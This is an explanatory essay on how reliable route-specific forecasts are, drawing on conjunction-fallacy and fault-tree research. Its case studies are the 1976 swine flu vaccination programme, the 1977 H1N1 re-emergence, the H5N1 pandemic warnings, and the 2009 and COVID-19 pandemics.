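# How reliable are forecasts that name the route to a pandemic or a dangerous AI capability?

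## Forecasts of an outcome and forecasts of the route to it

A forecast is a statement about whether or when an event will happen, often with a probability. Health agencies, intelligence services, insurers and AI researchers all forecast rare and dangerous events. Some of their forecasts name only the event, such as a pandemic within ten years or an AI system that can do a certain kind of work by 2030. Others also describe how it will happen, for example that a particular influenza virus will begin to pass from person to person, that a terrorist group will release a pathogen, or that a program will improve its own code until no human programmer can keep up. Naming the route lets people watch for it and try to stop it, but it also gives the forecast a second way to be wrong. If the expected virus stays in poultry, or the program never rewrites itself, people have to judge how much of the warning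 still applies.

Suppose an engineer in a port warns in December that a storm will breach the sea wall in the coming year and close the harbour for at least a week. The storm season passes and the wall holds. The mayor concludes that the engineer was wrong and spends the emergency fund elsewhere. In June the dockers strike, and the harbour closes for nine days. The engineer was right about the closure but wrong about its cause. The mayor's decision made sense only if harbour closures were almost always caused by storms.

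The *outcome* is the event that matters, however it happens. In this example, it is a closure of a week or more. A *route* is the mechanism or chain of steps by which a forecaster expects the outcome to happen, in this case a storm and then a breach. The engineer's forecast is *route-specific* because it is about the outcome happening by a named route. A *route-neutral* forecast gives the chance of the outcome by any route, including *unlisted routes*, which are those the forecaster did not name.

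Route-neutral forecasts usually rest on a *base rate*, which is how often similar outcomes have occurred in a comparable past period or group of cases. If the harbour closed for a week or more in 9 of the last 50 years, the base rate is 18% a year. When a trend has been measured, as is often the case in AI, forecasters may instead use *trend extrapolation*, continuing the trend without saying what will sustain it. A *capability jump* is a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger than the earlier trend would give for the same period.

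A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome if another event happens first, such as a 60% chance that the harbour closes for a week if the wall breaks. A *sign* is an observable event, named in advance, that would show that a route is opening or closing, such as a crack in the wall. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes experts who in 2015 picked three signs for a scenario in which AI upends white-collar work by about 2040. The experts looked for events that would correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with one another, so that each would add information.

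### How a route can fail

When the year is over, the engineer's forecast has ended in one of four ways.

| | The outcome occurs | The outcome does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **The route appears** | The wall breaks and the harbour closes. The forecast was right, provided that the breach caused the closure. | The wall breaks, but ships still dock. |
| **The route does not appear** | The wall holds and a strike closes the harbour. The outcome came by an unlisted route. | The wall holds and the harbour stays open. |

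The bottom right cell is usually very weak evidence against a forecast, though people tend to read it as a refutation. If the true chance of a closure is 18% a year, about four years in five should pass without one.

*Route failure* means that the named route does not appear by the stated time, that evidence rules it out, or that it appears without producing the outcome. These failures have different implications. If divers find that the wall sits on bedrock and cannot give way, the engineer can permanently rule out the storm as a route. If the storm just hasn't come yet, most of the original worry may still be justified the next year. A *median forecast* is the date that a forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come after as before or, for a group, the middle answer. Lateness is especially weak evidence against such a forecast, because the event should come late for about half of all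 good median forecasts.

Another route may also produce the outcome first, as the strike did. The outcome forecast is then right and the explanation wrong, even though the wall may be as weak as the engineer thought. Or the wall may break but the port stays open because ships can tie up at an inner quay, which counts against the 60% in the conditional forecast. In the most awkward case, the port shuts but nobody can establish the route. For example, a storm and a collision happen on the same night, the logs go missing, and the harbourmaster and the insurer disagree for years about which event shut the port.

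Forecasters have an interest in which of these labels is used. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years scoring the predictions of political experts. In a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book on the results, LeCompte lists seven defences that the experts offered when events did not match their forecasts, including that the forecast was right but the timing was off, that the event very nearly happened, and that an unlikely shock from outside intervened. Any of these can be true. But a forecaster who can choose among them after the fact can almost never be shown to be wrong, so it matters whether the original forecast gave a date and said what would count as the route appearing.

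### Why the route cannot be likelier than the outcome

If one counts each closure under whatever caused it, the probabilities add up simply:

P(outcome) = P(outcome by the named route) + P(outcome by any other route)

The last term cannot be negative, so the outcome by the named route can never be more likely than the outcome by any route. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the general principle the conjunction rule: the probability that A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability that B happens. This holds even when A makes B more likely.

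If the port has a 10% chance of a storm breaching the wall, and a breach has a 60% chance of closing the port, the forecast for closure by that route is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. That is a third of the 18% base rate for closures from any cause. The other 12% covers strikes, wrecks, silt and the other causes of closure in the past fifty years. If the storm route is ruled out, the 18% estimate should therefore fall somewhat but stay well above zero.

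The conditional forecast of 60% is consistent with the much lower 18% because it applies only to years in which the wall has already broken. A listener who forgets that condition may mistake the 60% for the overall probability.

The probability of a route falls quickly as steps are added. If a route has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, there is a 33% chance that all five happen. Karger and colleagues begin with a scenario of this sort, in which humanity stumbles into a great-power war in the 2030s. The war is fought with biological and nuclear weapons, and automated weapons systems amplify it until at least 600 million people are dead. Each detail makes the scenario clearer but also excludes some of the ways a terrible war could happen.

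### How people judge instead

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested the rule on 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension in the same year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which suit estimates that range over several powers of ten. The second group therefore gave the narrower event, on average, more than three times the probability that the first group gave the broader event that includes it.

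Students at the University of British Columbia made the same error about floods. One group put the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, while another put the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%. A third pair of questions, again for the forecasters, concerned a 30% fall in American oil consumption. The forecasters gave the fall alone a probability of 0.22%, and the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that this gap was smaller because anyone who imagines a collapse in oil use already thinks of high prices, so naming them adds little.

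A cause seems to raise the judged probability of an event more when the listener had not already thought of it. In another of their experiments, students ranked how likely a police investigation was to find various things about a secretive importer. Those who read that he "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked the killing as more likely, on average, than those who read only that he killed one of his employees. The researchers found that a motive raises the judged probability of an act most reliably when it is plausible, explains the act well and does not come to mind by itself. A good disaster scenario tends to have these three properties.

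The error is called the *conjunction fallacy*, and its best-known example concerns a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken and was a student activist. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Expertise did not help much in a medical version. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank how likely a patient with a given condition was to have various symptoms. On average, 91% ranked an untypical symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the untypical symptom alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge probability by how well a description fits their picture of the case, or by how easily it comes to mind, and that detail improves both. People also overestimate how likely a cause and its effect are to occur together, because it is easier to think about how likely the effect is given the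 cause, and that higher probability raises their estimate.

A second line of experiments tested what happens to the routes that a list leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a diagram of the kind engineers draw to show how a system can fail, in this case a car that will not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Students divided 100 starting failures among the branches. Other students did the same with a diagram that left out three of the six. If they had noticed the gap, they would have moved everything that belonged to the missing branches into "all other problems". The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

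| Who answered, and which branches were missing | "All other problems" with the full diagram | With the shortened diagram | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The groups were small (13 mechanics saw the full diagram and 16 the short one), but the shortfall is large in every row. Students gave the unlisted causes about a third of the weight they should have, and mechanics about half. Both assigned the rest to the branches still shown. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought it less likely that the car would fail to start for any reason. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important.

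Slovic and colleagues give a real engineering example, the Teton Dam, which collapsed in 1976. A congressional committee blamed the engineers' certainty that they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction. At the time, about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, yet engineers did not usually calculate a probability of failure for a new dam. The Teton engineers had dealt with the routes to failure they knew about, but the base rate also included failures by other routes.

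Tetlock's exercises came closest to ordinary scenario planning. He had political experts imagine in detail various ways Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. According to Bryan Caplan's 2006 summary on the economics site Econlib, the experts' probabilities for the alternatives added up to about 100% before the exercise and, for Canada, to 158% on average afterwards. The exercise also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, which reduced their accuracy, although LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited.

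More detail made the excess worse, and people inflated the probabilities of scenarios of change more than those of scenarios in which things stayed the same. The effect was strongest among subject specialists whom Tetlock classed as "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own. In most of his tests, foxes forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain the world by one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them from this inflation. According to LeCompte, when Tetlock's team pointed out that the totals were impossible, hedgehogs tended to go back to their earlier figures, while foxes moved toward the relative weights that the stories had suggested to them.

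The results of the car experiment and the Canadian one are more consistent than they may seem. In both, people assigned more probability to the possibilities they were considering. The students with the car diagram had to make their answers sum to 100, so they gave the listed causes more probability at the expense of the unlisted ones. Tetlock's experts considered one scenario after another without that constraint, and their total probability rose.

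### What can be said for naming the route

Rewording a question can make some of these errors much less common. In one problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. With this wording, 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. Only 25% did so when the question was about how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11% did when students also had to say first how many of the 100 were over 55. A forecaster can use the same method by asking how many of 100 comparable decades would contain a pandemic, and how many of those pandemics would come from birds. Rewording does not always work. When the researchers changed the Linda question to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still got it wrong.

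A stronger objection applies to the Istanbul result in particular. No forecaster saw both questions, so no individual contradicted himself. Those who read about Poland learned of a way for relations to collapse that the others may not have considered, which is a good reason to raise the estimate for the outcome. On this view, the mistake may be the 0.14% estimate, which was too low because the forecasters who gave it had not thought of enough routes. The experiment cannot show which reading is right. The follow-up to the car study supports the objection, since people who saw fewer causes thought the failure itself less likely. But the objection does not explain the error of the physicians, who saw the single symptom and the pair of symptoms on the same page and wrongly ranked the pair as more likely.

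People who saw the car diagram may also have reasonably assumed that whoever drew it had included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they call credibility, against two others, that missing causes do not come to mind and that the categories are ambiguous. Even if this assumption is a fair excuse for a student in an experiment, it does not excuse a forecaster who wrote the list.

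A forecast that names a route can reveal dangers that base rates miss. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who treated the largest recent flood as the upper limit and had great difficulty conceiving of one that had never occurred. They also describe the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which had five emergency cooling systems. Its designers meant the systems to be independent, so a failure of all five together should have been extremely rare. But the systems' control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Counting past failures of single cooling systems would not have revealed this danger, but someone who traced the cables and asked what a fire would do could have found it.

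The same attention can mislead people. When biologists in the 1970s raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms might escape from recombinant DNA laboratories, the scarier scenarios got more publicity, and in much of the debate people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate that probability.

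## The swine flu forecast of 1976

In March 1976 the United States government set out to vaccinate the country's whole population against an influenza virus that had been found at a single army camp. The forecast behind the plan was that a virus from pigs had begun to pass between people and might cause a pandemic by the next winter.

Training resumed at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, on 5 January, in bitter cold and crowded quarters, and a wave of respiratory illness followed. Much of it came from A/Victoria, the influenza strain then common, but five soldiers had a different virus, and one of them died on 4 February. By 13 February three laboratories had identified this virus as swine influenza. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that army researchers then found eight more cases by testing stored blood, bringing the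 total to 13. None of the nine patients they interviewed had been near pigs in the previous six months. From antibodies in a sample of recruits, the researchers estimated about 230 infections, or 142 under a stricter definition of a case.

The last known swine influenza patient entered hospital on 9 February. Later that month doctors tested 95 people with feverish respiratory illness at the camp, and found A/Victoria in 55 and swine influenza in none. Health officials searched the rest of New Jersey and also found only A/Victoria. Gaydos and colleagues still do not know why the swine virus stopped spreading, but recruits had little contact with outsiders, many older people had some immunity, and A/Victoria may have crowded it out.

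### How the specialists reasoned

Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the decision from files and interviews at the request of the health secretary who took office in 1977. In their account, the virus had spread from person to person on a scale that nobody had seen away from pigs since the late 1920s. Both of its surface proteins differed from those of the influenza viruses then circulating, a change called an antigenic shift, so immunity to those viruses would not help. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it. Shifts in 1957 and 1968 had each led to a pandemic, and leading experts assumed that the next one would too.

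The virus also resembled the one blamed for the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. The evidence for that link was indirect, since nobody could isolate influenza viruses until the 1930s. Krause (2006) explains in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that survivors of 1918 carried antibodies to swine-type virus, and that researchers believed the 1918 virus had passed into pigs in the Midwest and persisted there. This evidence did not show how deadly the new virus would be, and no laboratory test could measure that.

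Two theories about timing made the find seem less like a fluke. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected influenza specialists, argued in the *New York Times* on 13 February that pandemics came every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so the next was due in about 1979. According to the other theory, a small number of influenza types recur, each returning once enough people without immunity have been born. The 1957 virus supposedly resembled that of 1889, and the 1968 virus that of 1898, so the swine type of 1918 was a natural candidate to come next.

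Neither theory gave 1976 as the date. Kilbourne's arithmetic gave 1979, and the two doctors who proposed recycling had written in 1973 that a swine-like virus would emerge in about 1985–1991. Yet Walter Dowdle, who ran the virology laboratory at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), remembers people noticing that a predicted strain had arrived "almost on schedule". In *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006), he adds that no evidence at the time suggested that a pandemic would or would not occur. The cycle itself was doubtful, since a review of 250 years of records, cited by Neustadt and Fineberg, found gaps of 10 to 49 years between definite pandemics.

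### From a possibility to a programme

The CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on 10 March. Everyone agreed that a pandemic was possible. Kilbourne thought it very likely, while most of the others seem to have privately put the chance at between 2% and 20%. They did not state these figures at the meeting, because they regarded them as personal judgments, not science. They gave them to Neustadt and Fineberg only after they knew that no pandemic had come, so hindsight may have lowered them.

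It is also unclear what the numbers referred to. Some members may have estimated the chance that the virus would spread separately from the chance that it would be as severe as in 1918. If both were 2%, the chance of both happening was 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. Within two weeks, officials were describing the risk in much more definite terms.

| March 1976 | Who | The forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | The advisers | A pandemic is possible (privately, mostly 2% to 20%) |
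| 13th | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memo | "a strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza in 1976–77 |
| 15th | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | "The projections are that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24th | President Gerald Ford, to the press | "a very real possibility" of an epidemic unless the country acted |

Mathews seems to have reached his figure of one million deaths by doubling the 1918 toll, because the population had doubled since then. When he asked an official for the probability of a pandemic, the official answered "unknown". Mathews took this to mean at least more than zero, and thought that was enough, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to act on. By that reasoning, a 2% chance and a 20% chance led to the same decision, so there was little reason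 to press the experts for a number.

Ford asked Congress for $135 million to make vaccine for every American. Sencer's memo had combined two decisions with different deadlines: whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. Manufacturers had to start within weeks, because they grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters that fertilised them. Nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it. On 10 March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, had asked what evidence would lead them to store the vaccine instead of immunising everyone. A reporter who was in the room said nobody answered him.

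By late June there was still no swine flu anywhere, including the southern hemisphere, where the influenza season was approaching its peak. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and stood beside Ford at the announcement, now wanted to stockpile the vaccine and use it only if the virus returned. Most of the advisers voted to go ahead. Trials had shown that one dose did not work well in children, and insurers refused to cover the manufacturers until Congress made the government liable for claims.

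Vaccination began on 1 October. In late November doctors in Minnesota began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis, in vaccinated people. By 14 December the CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in people vaccinated during the month before they fell ill. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed it on a mass scale. It had reached 40 to 45 million people, depending on the source. In January the CDC's advisers reviewed data that put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 vaccinations, eleven times the rate without vaccination, and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths. During the campaign, investigators found one human case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

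### Was it a mistake?

Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the specialists had too little evidence to be so confident, though they do not say that the evidence contradicted the specialists' conclusions. In *Reflections*, the report's closing chapter, they describe experts "overconfident in theories validated through but two or three pandemics" and say that no disinterested scientist had checked the logic of those theories. They also think that private aims contributed to the confidence, because Kilbourne and others saw a chance to show the country what preventive medicine could do.

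Their other main criticism is that nobody had said in advance what would change the plan. Congress's auditors had recommended formal points for reevaluation, and Sencer replied that there had been three, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg answer that a review needs something to check against. Ford had heard in March that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown. Both statements were still true in August, after months without a case, so he had no grounds to reconsider. Neustadt and Fineberg would have had officials list their assumptions and put probabilities on them or, if the doctors were unwilling to do that, answer Alexander's question. Sencer could have made the vaccine at once and tied its use to a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size.

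The CDC objected to waiting because its staff believed a pandemic strain could be widespread in less than two months, while a vaccination campaign would take two or three and each injection needed another two weeks to work. One state commissioner who had held back told Neustadt and Fineberg that in a real emergency the state could have vaccinated everyone within reach in six weeks, and other leading sceptics claimed that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months. The campaign's pace gives the CDC some support. Even at the rate of its best week, when it vaccinated 6.4 million people, covering the country would have taken more than seven months. But demand was weak because there was no disease, so a frightened public and its doctors could probably have moved faster.

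Thirty years later, Sencer defended the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), written with the official who had managed the programme at the CDC. They point out that specialists had for once found a new strain early enough to make vaccine before the next season, and that influenza vaccines had a good safety record. They add that a quiet spring did not prove much, since the first American outbreak of 1918 came in April and the disease became widespread only in late summer. When lives are at stake, they argue, it is better to overreact than to underreact, but they accept that starting to vaccinate on the evidence from Fort Dix alone is open to serious question. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, concedes less and still defends vaccinating immediately rather than stockpiling as the best reading of the science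 in an unprecedented situation.

A rough calculation supports the programme's defenders more than its reputation would suggest. The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans. If swine flu had been as deadly, and the vaccine had prevented 70% of deaths among the fifth of the population who received it, vaccination would have saved more than 8,000 lives, against about 20 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome. On these assumptions, vaccination would on average prevent more deaths than it caused if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 1 in 400, and even 2% is well above that.

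However, this compares vaccinating with doing nothing, while Alexander and Sabin were proposing to make the vaccine and wait. It also uses the odds estimated in March. By October the virus had not been detected for eight months, and the officials in charge had not revised the estimate and did not yet know how large the risk of side effects was. The decision to manufacture the vaccine therefore looks sound, but the decision to start injecting people in October without reassessing the odds looks much less sound.

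### The H1N1 virus that did spread

In late 1977 a different influenza virus spread from east to west across the Soviet Union, reaching the United States by January 1978. This "Russian flu" was mild and belonged to the H1N1 subtype, which had circulated in people from 1947 to 1957. It mainly affected people in their mid-twenties and younger, who had been born too late to have been exposed to it earlier.

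The 1977 virus did not come from pigs and probably came from a laboratory. In 1978 the virologists Nakajima, Desselberger and Palese compared its genetic material with that of older strains and found that it closely matched viruses from 1950. A virus hardly changes in a laboratory freezer, but influenza viruses mutate constantly as they pass from host to host, so one that had spread unnoticed for 27 years should have looked quite different.

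Researchers agree less on how the virus got out. Someone may have become infected by accident in a laboratory, or a vaccine trial may have used live virus that was not weak enough. Palese wrote in 2004, citing a personal communication from the Chinese virologist C. M. Chu, that trials in the Far East had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. No published record of such a trial confirms this. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall reviewed the evidence in 2015 and judged the virus too similar to the old strains for a natural origin to be likely, but they could not determine whether an accident or a trial had released it.

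An H1N1 virus spread round the world in 1977, within two years of the date that Kilbourne's cycle gave, but this supports the forecast less than it seems to. In 1976 virologists labelled the Fort Dix virus Hsw1N1 and treated it as distinct from the human H1N1 of the 1950s. They only later put both under one name. American officials planned to buy a new vaccine for the 1977 Russian strain, although they had swine flu vaccine left over. The recycling theory did not do well either. It required a virus to stay away until most people with immunity had died, but this one came back after twenty years, when most adults still had some immunity. If a laboratory or a trial released the virus, the date of its return is not evidence about natural cycles.

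The broader forecast, that some new or returning influenza virus would soon spread worldwide, held up better, but how much better depends on what counts as a pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg, writing while the virus was still spreading, listed 1977–78 with 1957 and 1968 as a shift with wide effects. Harrington, Kackos and Webby (2021), in *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness*, count four influenza pandemics since 1900, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and leave out 1977. If 1977 does count, the virus came by a route the specialists had not listed. They had considered pigs, birds and the slow turnover of human immunity, but their published reasoning did not include old strains kept in laboratory freezers. The alarm over Fort Dix may even have prompted researchers somewhere to take old H1N1 viruses out of storage and work on vaccines. Nobody has shown that this happened,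 but if it did, the forecast helped cause the outbreak that seems to confirm it.

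## Bird flu as the expected next pandemic

In 1997 an H5N1 influenza virus from poultry infected 18 people in Hong Kong and killed six. Until then nobody had evidence that H5N1 could kill a person. Specialists have treated it as the leading candidate for the next pandemic for most of the time since, but other viruses caused the two pandemics that occurred in that period.

*H5N1 Outbreaks and Enzootic Influenza* (Webster, Peiris and colleagues, 2006) traces the virus to geese in southern China in 1996. Hong Kong killed all its domestic poultry and that version disappeared, but related ones kept emerging from geese and ducks, and one spread across much of East and Southeast Asia. By December 2005, H5N1 had infected more than 130 people and killed 70, and the virus and the culls to contain it had killed more than 140 million domestic birds. The virus had also begun to kill wild waterfowl, which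 usually carry influenza without harm. More than 5,000 birds died at Qinghai Lake in China within about two months.

The Fort Dix virus of 1976 had spread between soldiers but killed only one. H5N1 killed about half of its known patients, but nearly all of them had caught it from birds. To cause a pandemic, it still had to start spreading easily between people. As Harrington and colleagues explain, bird influenza viruses attach best to a sugar on the surface of birds' cells, while cells in the human airway mostly carry a slightly different form. A virus may get past this barrier by gradual mutation or by reassortment, in which it swaps genes with a human influenza virus infecting the same animal or person. According to RFE/RL (2005), American scientists reported in October 2005 that the 1918 virus was itself a bird strain that had jumped to humans, which made it seem less hypothetical that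 H5N1 could start spreading easily between people.

By then H5N1 had been infecting people on and off for eight years without becoming able to spread easily between them, and some people concluded that it probably never would. Webster and colleagues called this complacency and compared it to living on a geological fault without preparing for earthquakes. They also pointed to SARS, a severe pneumonia that had spread to 26 countries in 2002–03. The coronavirus that caused it had probably been crossing from animals into people for many years before it could spread from person to person.

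### The forecasts of 2003 to 2006

Webster and Walker wrote in *Influenza* (2003) that the world was "teetering on the edge of a pandemic". The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote in a 2005 paper, quoted by Third World Network, that the world was closer to an influenza pandemic than at any time since 1968.

Estimates of how many people would die differed by a factor of more than 100. CIDRAP's *Scale of flu pandemic not predictable, WHO says* (2004), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that winter's estimates. The Register's *Bird flu pandemic inevitable, says WHO* (2005) and the United Nations' *Press Conference by UN System Senior Coordinator for Avian, Human Influenza* (2005) give two from September 2005.

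| Date | Who | Deaths worldwide in a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Until late 2004 | WHO | 2 to 7 million |
| November 2004 | Shigeru Omi, WHO's director for the Western Pacific | 20 to 50 million, possibly 100 million |
| By December 2004 | Michael Osterholm, director of CIDRAP | up to 177 million |
| 7 September 2005 | WHO, at a summit in Sri Lanka | 1 to 7 million |
| 29 September 2005 | David Nabarro, the UN's influenza coordinator | 5 to 150 million |

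One researcher in Pittsburgh applied the 72% death rate among recent confirmed patients to a pandemic and estimated up to a billion deaths. The head of WHO's influenza programme rejected this, partly because doctors might have been missing milder cases.

All these figures are forecasts of how many people would die if a pandemic happened, so the absence of an H5N1 pandemic does not show that they were wrong. Nabarro gave 150 million deaths as the top of his range and said that preparation would decide where in the range the toll fell. A retrospective from the STEPS Centre, a British research group, nonetheless describes the warning of 150 million deaths as "way off the mark". WHO's statement in December 2004 that 2 to 7 million people would die even in the best case is easier to score. Osterholm objected that this was unrealistically low, but the next pandemic killed fewer than 400,000 people.

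Officials discussing the likelihood of a pandemic often moved between the claim that one would come and the claim that bird flu would cause it. Nabarro was certain of another influenza pandemic at some time and "almost certain" of one soon. He called it "very likely" that the bird virus would cross into people. WHO qualified his remarks within hours, according to RFE/RL. Jai Narain, the WHO official who spoke in Sri Lanka, said the only question about an avian influenza pandemic was when it would come. Osterholm kept the two claims separate. PRB, an American population research organisation, quotes him as sure that another pandemic would come but unable to say that it would be H5N1.

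Few of these people gave a probability. De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts at a meeting on pandemic influenza, and their median estimate was about a 15% chance that H5N1 would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. That is high for a single route. CIDRAP's 2007 commentary *A severe pandemic is not overdue* used a rate of about three influenza pandemics a century, which gives roughly a 9% chance of one from any source in three years. The experts could reasonably go above this base rate because they had specific knowledge about H5N1. But if the other routes kept most of their usual risk, the total chance of an influenza pandemic by 2009 should have been over 20%, and the 15% for H5N1 alone left out a substantial part of it.

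American officials also forecast when one step on the route to a pandemic might happen. In March 2006 the interior secretary, Gale Norton, said that H5N1 was increasingly likely to appear in birds in the United States, "possibly as early as this year" (PBS News Hour, *Administration Warns Bird Flu Expected in U.S. This Year*, 2006). It did not appear that year. A related H5 virus arrived in late 2014. The lineage that now infects American birds and cattle arrived around the start of 2022, more than a decade later than forecast, and no pandemic has followed.

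### The two pandemics that came

The 2009 pandemic began in North America with an H1N1 virus whose genes came from bird, human and pig viruses that had mixed in pigs. Fineberg (2014), in *Pandemic Preparedness and Response*, dates the first confirmed cases to February and March in Mexico. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported more than 26,000 cases, and WHO declared a pandemic two days later. Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 decision, chaired the committee that reviewed the response for WHO.

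The early reports from Mexico were alarming. Of 899 hospital patients, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Later estimates of worldwide deaths ranged from about 106,000 to 396,000, similar to a fairly mild year of ordinary influenza, although a much larger share of the dead than usual were children and young adults.

Planners were wrong about the animal, the place and the severity. Qualls, Levitt and colleagues (2017) write in *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* that the American strategy of 2007 expected a severe H5N1 pandemic that would start overseas. Instead, laboratories first identified the new virus in patients in California. According to Chatham House's *The next pandemic* (2022), specialists had been watching southern China because earlier influenza pandemics had emerged there.

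The second pandemic, COVID-19, was caused by a coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2, rather than an influenza virus. The origin of SARS-CoV-2 is still in dispute. WHO later estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, by the end of 2021, which is within the range that Nabarro gave in 2005 for an influenza pandemic. His forecast would have been right about both the event and its scale if it had left out the word "influenza" and if "soon" had meant within 15 years.

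There had been some warning of this route too. SARS had infected 8,096 people and killed 774 before isolation and quarantine stopped it. Perlman (2024), in *Recent pandemics and informed predictions*, notes that several studies before 2019 had found SARS-like coronaviruses in bats that could infect human cells. Planners made no use of these findings, and Perlman doubts that anyone would have funded a vaccine or drug because of them.

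### Which preparations carried over

The preparations that helped most in 2009 did not depend on H5N1. In 2005, after SARS, WHO's member states revised the International Health Regulations. The old rules required countries to report a fixed list of diseases, and the new ones replaced that list with a procedure for judging any unusual event. Fineberg's committee found that this procedure and the new national contact offices worked well. Influenza plans were in place in 74 countries. WHO's laboratory network identified the virus quickly, and researchers had the first candidate vaccine viruses within 32 days of the emergency declaration. WHO also sent more than 3 million courses of antiviral drugs to 72 countries. Most of these preparations were specific to influenza, but they would have worked for almost any influenza virus.

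The assumption about severity caused more trouble. More than half of the known H5N1 patients had died, so planners expected any new pandemic virus to be deadly, and before 2009 WHO said so on its website. But WHO's formal phases depended only on how far a virus had spread. When a fairly mild virus met the criteria for the highest phase, the public could not tell what WHO meant by a pandemic. The American plan included a severity index, but according to Qualls and colleagues it was of limited use because it relied on infection and death rates that nobody could measure well in the first weeks.

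Vaccine production was also slow. American supplies became available in October, about six months after laboratories identified the virus. WHO had asked richer countries to donate vaccine for poorer ones, but by the time it had doses to distribute, the threat and the demand had largely gone (Branswell, 2019, *The last pandemic was a 'quiet killer.'*).

Less of this preparation carried over to COVID-19. Chatham House reports that most countries' plans assumed influenza, though Asian countries hit by SARS tended to consider coronaviruses too. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. It focused mainly on coping with illness and death, and too little on stopping the spread. Officials had no system ready for large-scale testing and contact tracing.

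The American guidelines of 2017 had a similar weakness in a small detail. They advised people who lived with a patient to stay at home for up to three days, which suits influenza because its symptoms appear quickly. COVID-19 symptoms can take up to two weeks to appear, and many governments at first set quarantine at 14 days. The guidelines' broader measures, such as closing schools, working from home and cancelling large gatherings, could be used against either disease. Stocks of influenza drugs did not help against COVID-19. But researchers had studied coronaviruses for fifty years, and Perlman credits that work with showing how the new virus copied itself and which of its parts drugs might attack.

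### Can anyone pick the next virus?

After 2009, health agencies tried to choose candidates more systematically. In 2010 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced a tool that experts use to score an animal influenza virus on ten properties, including its spread among laboratory animals, existing human immunity and the number of human infections. WHO followed with a similar tool in 2016. The tools help agencies decide which viruses to study first, but Harrington and colleagues stress that neither predicts which virus will cause the next pandemic. *CEIRR Risk Assessment Pipeline executive reports on H5N1 highly pathogenic avian influenza* (Anderson, 2026) describes an American programme in which six research centres collect data for these assessments.

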